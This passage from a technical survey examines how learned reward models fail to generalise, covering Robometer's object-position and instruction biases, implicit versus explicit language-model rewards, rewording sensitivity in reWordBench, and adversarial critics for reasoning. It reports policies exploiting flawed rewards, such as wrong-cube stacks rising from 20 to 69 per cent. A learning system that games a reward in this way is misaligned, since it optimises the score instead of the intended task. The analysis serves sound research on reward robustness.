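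Missing information accounts for some of these errors. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes progress as a hidden state that depends on what happened earlier, so a single image may not reveal it. In *ProgressCompass* (2026), each model's error fell by 77 to 82 per cent when it was given the right context. Without that context, even a model given the whole history produced estimates far from the true progress.

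Luo and colleagues found that a broadly trained reward can also depend on an object's position. In a stacking task, a simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube started in the second of two positions. With the decoy in that position, training on Robometer's reward raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. When the two cubes swapped places, the same training reduced wrong stacks from 18 per cent to none, so a test of that arrangement alone would have missed the problem.

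In the drawer task, Robometer appeared to respond to the type of task but not to which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction from the middle drawer to the upper one, it still gave higher scores to opening the middle drawer. RoboReward had the same weakness. Training on its reward raised success by 5.9 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. Robometer pairs videos with the wrong instruction as a safeguard, but this evidently did not cover the drawer case well. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

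They also found a fix that doesn't change the reward model. After each simulated episode, they return every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, render the images again and score the new images instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, because the new images show it closed. With this reward, wrong stacks disappeared and correct ones rose from 19 to 82 per cent. Like TRAIL's constraining sets, the method uses outside information about what is irrelevant, here from the instruction and the simulator.

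### Two meanings of "generative reward model"

The same question about breadth applies to reward models for language, since they too start from networks pretrained on huge amounts of data. The term "generative reward model" can refer to two kinds of model. One kind scores a response by the probability that a language model assigns to it. The other takes the response as input and generates a written judgement of it. A simple version of the second kind prompts a language model with the question of whether the response is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward.

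Both kinds use probabilities from a generative model, but only the first uses the probability of the behaviour itself. The second kind, which writes verdicts, is more like a discriminator because it judges a finished response. RoboReward is of the second kind because it outputs a grade.

The most common likelihood-based version is the implicit reward

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained language model, π_ref usually a copy from before training, and β a constant. It follows from the formula in the last section for the best policy under a penalty for straying from the old one. Solving that formula for the reward gives the expression above plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

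This has a similar form to FORM's likelihood reward, which is also a difference between two log-probabilities. If π modelled the expert's responses and π_ref the imitator's, r would be β times the log ratio between expert and imitator. But π_ref stays frozen, whereas FORM's second model follows the imitator as it learns. A larger difference is in how π is trained. FORM fits its model of the expert to the expert's data, while an implicit reward model is trained as a classifier on pairs of responses, each labelled with the better one, using the same formula that Tien and colleagues used for pairs of trajectories.

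### Implicit rewards and changes of wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares the implicit reward with an explicit one. The explicit model adds a linear layer that turns the language model's internal representation of the whole response into a reward. Both versions start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward, so this comparison is much cleaner than the one between FORM and GAIfO.

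In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained an explicit and an implicit reward to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit one was right only about 2 per cent of the time, far below chance.

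A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy at picking the better of two responses.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75 | 65 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 67 | 60 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62 | 72 |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 97 | 97 |
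| Maths | Maths problems from another benchmark | 99 | 52 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 51 | 52 |

This happens because an implicit reward learns about particular words. For example, suppose a response is one word long, and training teaches the model to prefer "Yes" to "No". The table shows each word's probability before and after training, and its implicit reward with β = 1.

| Response | Before | After | Reward |
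|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 81% | +0.99 |
| No | 20% | 1% | −3.01 |
| Certainly | 30% | 11% | −1.01 |
| Never | 20% | 7% | −1.01 |

Probabilities must add up to one, so the gain for "Yes" comes partly from lowering the probability of "Certainly", which means the same. "Certainly" and "Never" end up with equal implicit rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that this always happens with unseen one-word responses when training changes only the model's output layer. With longer responses the result can be worse than a tie, because raising the probability of one word lowers that of its likely substitutes, which are often the words a paraphrase would use. The explicit reward avoids this because "Yes" and "Certainly" have similar internal representations, so raising the reward of one tends to raise that of the other.

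Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network of points that visit each point once. On new examples, the implicit model was right 99 per cent of the time and the explicit model 98 per cent. Yet the implicit model could not produce a single correct cycle, so learning to recognise cycles had not required learning to produce them.

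### What this means for likelihood rewards

These results show that using a likelihood does not by itself make a reward robust. The implicit reward depends on every word of a response, including words that don't affect its meaning. Similarly, a passing shadow can affect VIPER's reward more than a dropped block does.

These results are weaker evidence against FORM. The argument that FORM is robust rests partly on training each of its models to predict everything in a single data set, and implicit reward models aren't trained this way. Razin and colleagues compared two ways of reading a reward out of a model that learns from comparisons, whereas a test of FORM's argument would have to vary the training method. FORM can also copy a fixed distractor, but that ability has no counterpart here because a paraphrase changes words throughout the response.

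The evidence is also more mixed than the paraphrasing experiment suggests. Among models trained on chat, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one on reworded responses, but rewording had reduced its accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 9 for the explicit reward. The implicit reward was also 10 points more accurate on maths and code, which Razin and colleagues do not explain. They report that their main conclusions about explicit rewards also hold for the version that uses the probability of "Yes", so the two kinds of "generative" reward generalise differently.

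### Reworded inputs and broad pretraining

Explicit reward models are also sensitive to rewording. *reWordBench* (2025) changed the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not affect which response is better. Accuracy fell substantially even after small changes, sometimes to well below chance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the benchmark's 28 transformations, which include paraphrasing, translating text into another language and back, and converting it to speech and back.

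Broad pretraining had therefore not stopped changes in wording from affecting these models' scores. *reWordBench* reduced the problem by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on a set of difficult chat examples and also helped with transformations other than paraphrasing. The designer still has to decide in advance which differences the model should ignore, as with random image distortions for a discriminator.

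### Adversarial rewards for language models

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies GAIL's two-player game to language models that reason in writing before they answer. The demonstrations are expert answers to questions. A policy learns to produce similar answers, while a critic learns to tell the policy's answers from the expert ones. Both learn to reason through reinforcement learning, so the critic is a reward model that writes its verdicts and is trained adversarially. The method suits tasks that have expert answers but no program that can check new ones.

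Pretraining a critic on broad data doesn't change its training objective, which is to distinguish expert answers from the model's. If all the expert answers come from one textbook, the critic can identify them by their layout and recurring phrases, just as it can identify a robot imitator by its recoloured gripper. A more capable critic may detect more such differences. Unlike a robot with the wrong gripper, a language model can change its style, so these differences disappear once it writes like the textbook. Until then, it is rewarded for matching the textbook's style as well as for sound reasoning.

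*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and keeps the learned reward after training. The reward trains the policy, ranks candidate answers and helps find the step where an argument first goes wrong. Its uses after training are exposed to reuse shift. A stylistic habit that the expert and policy shared during training has no effect on the adversarial training, but it could matter when the reward scores another model's work.

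*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains its discriminator to score short slices of the reasoning, because judgements of a whole chain of thought were often unreliable. The training objective combines the usual adversarial term with a reward for slice scores that agree with whether the final answer was correct. This reward encourages the discriminator to keep using relevant features even after the policy's text has come to resemble the reference text, but it requires known correct answers.
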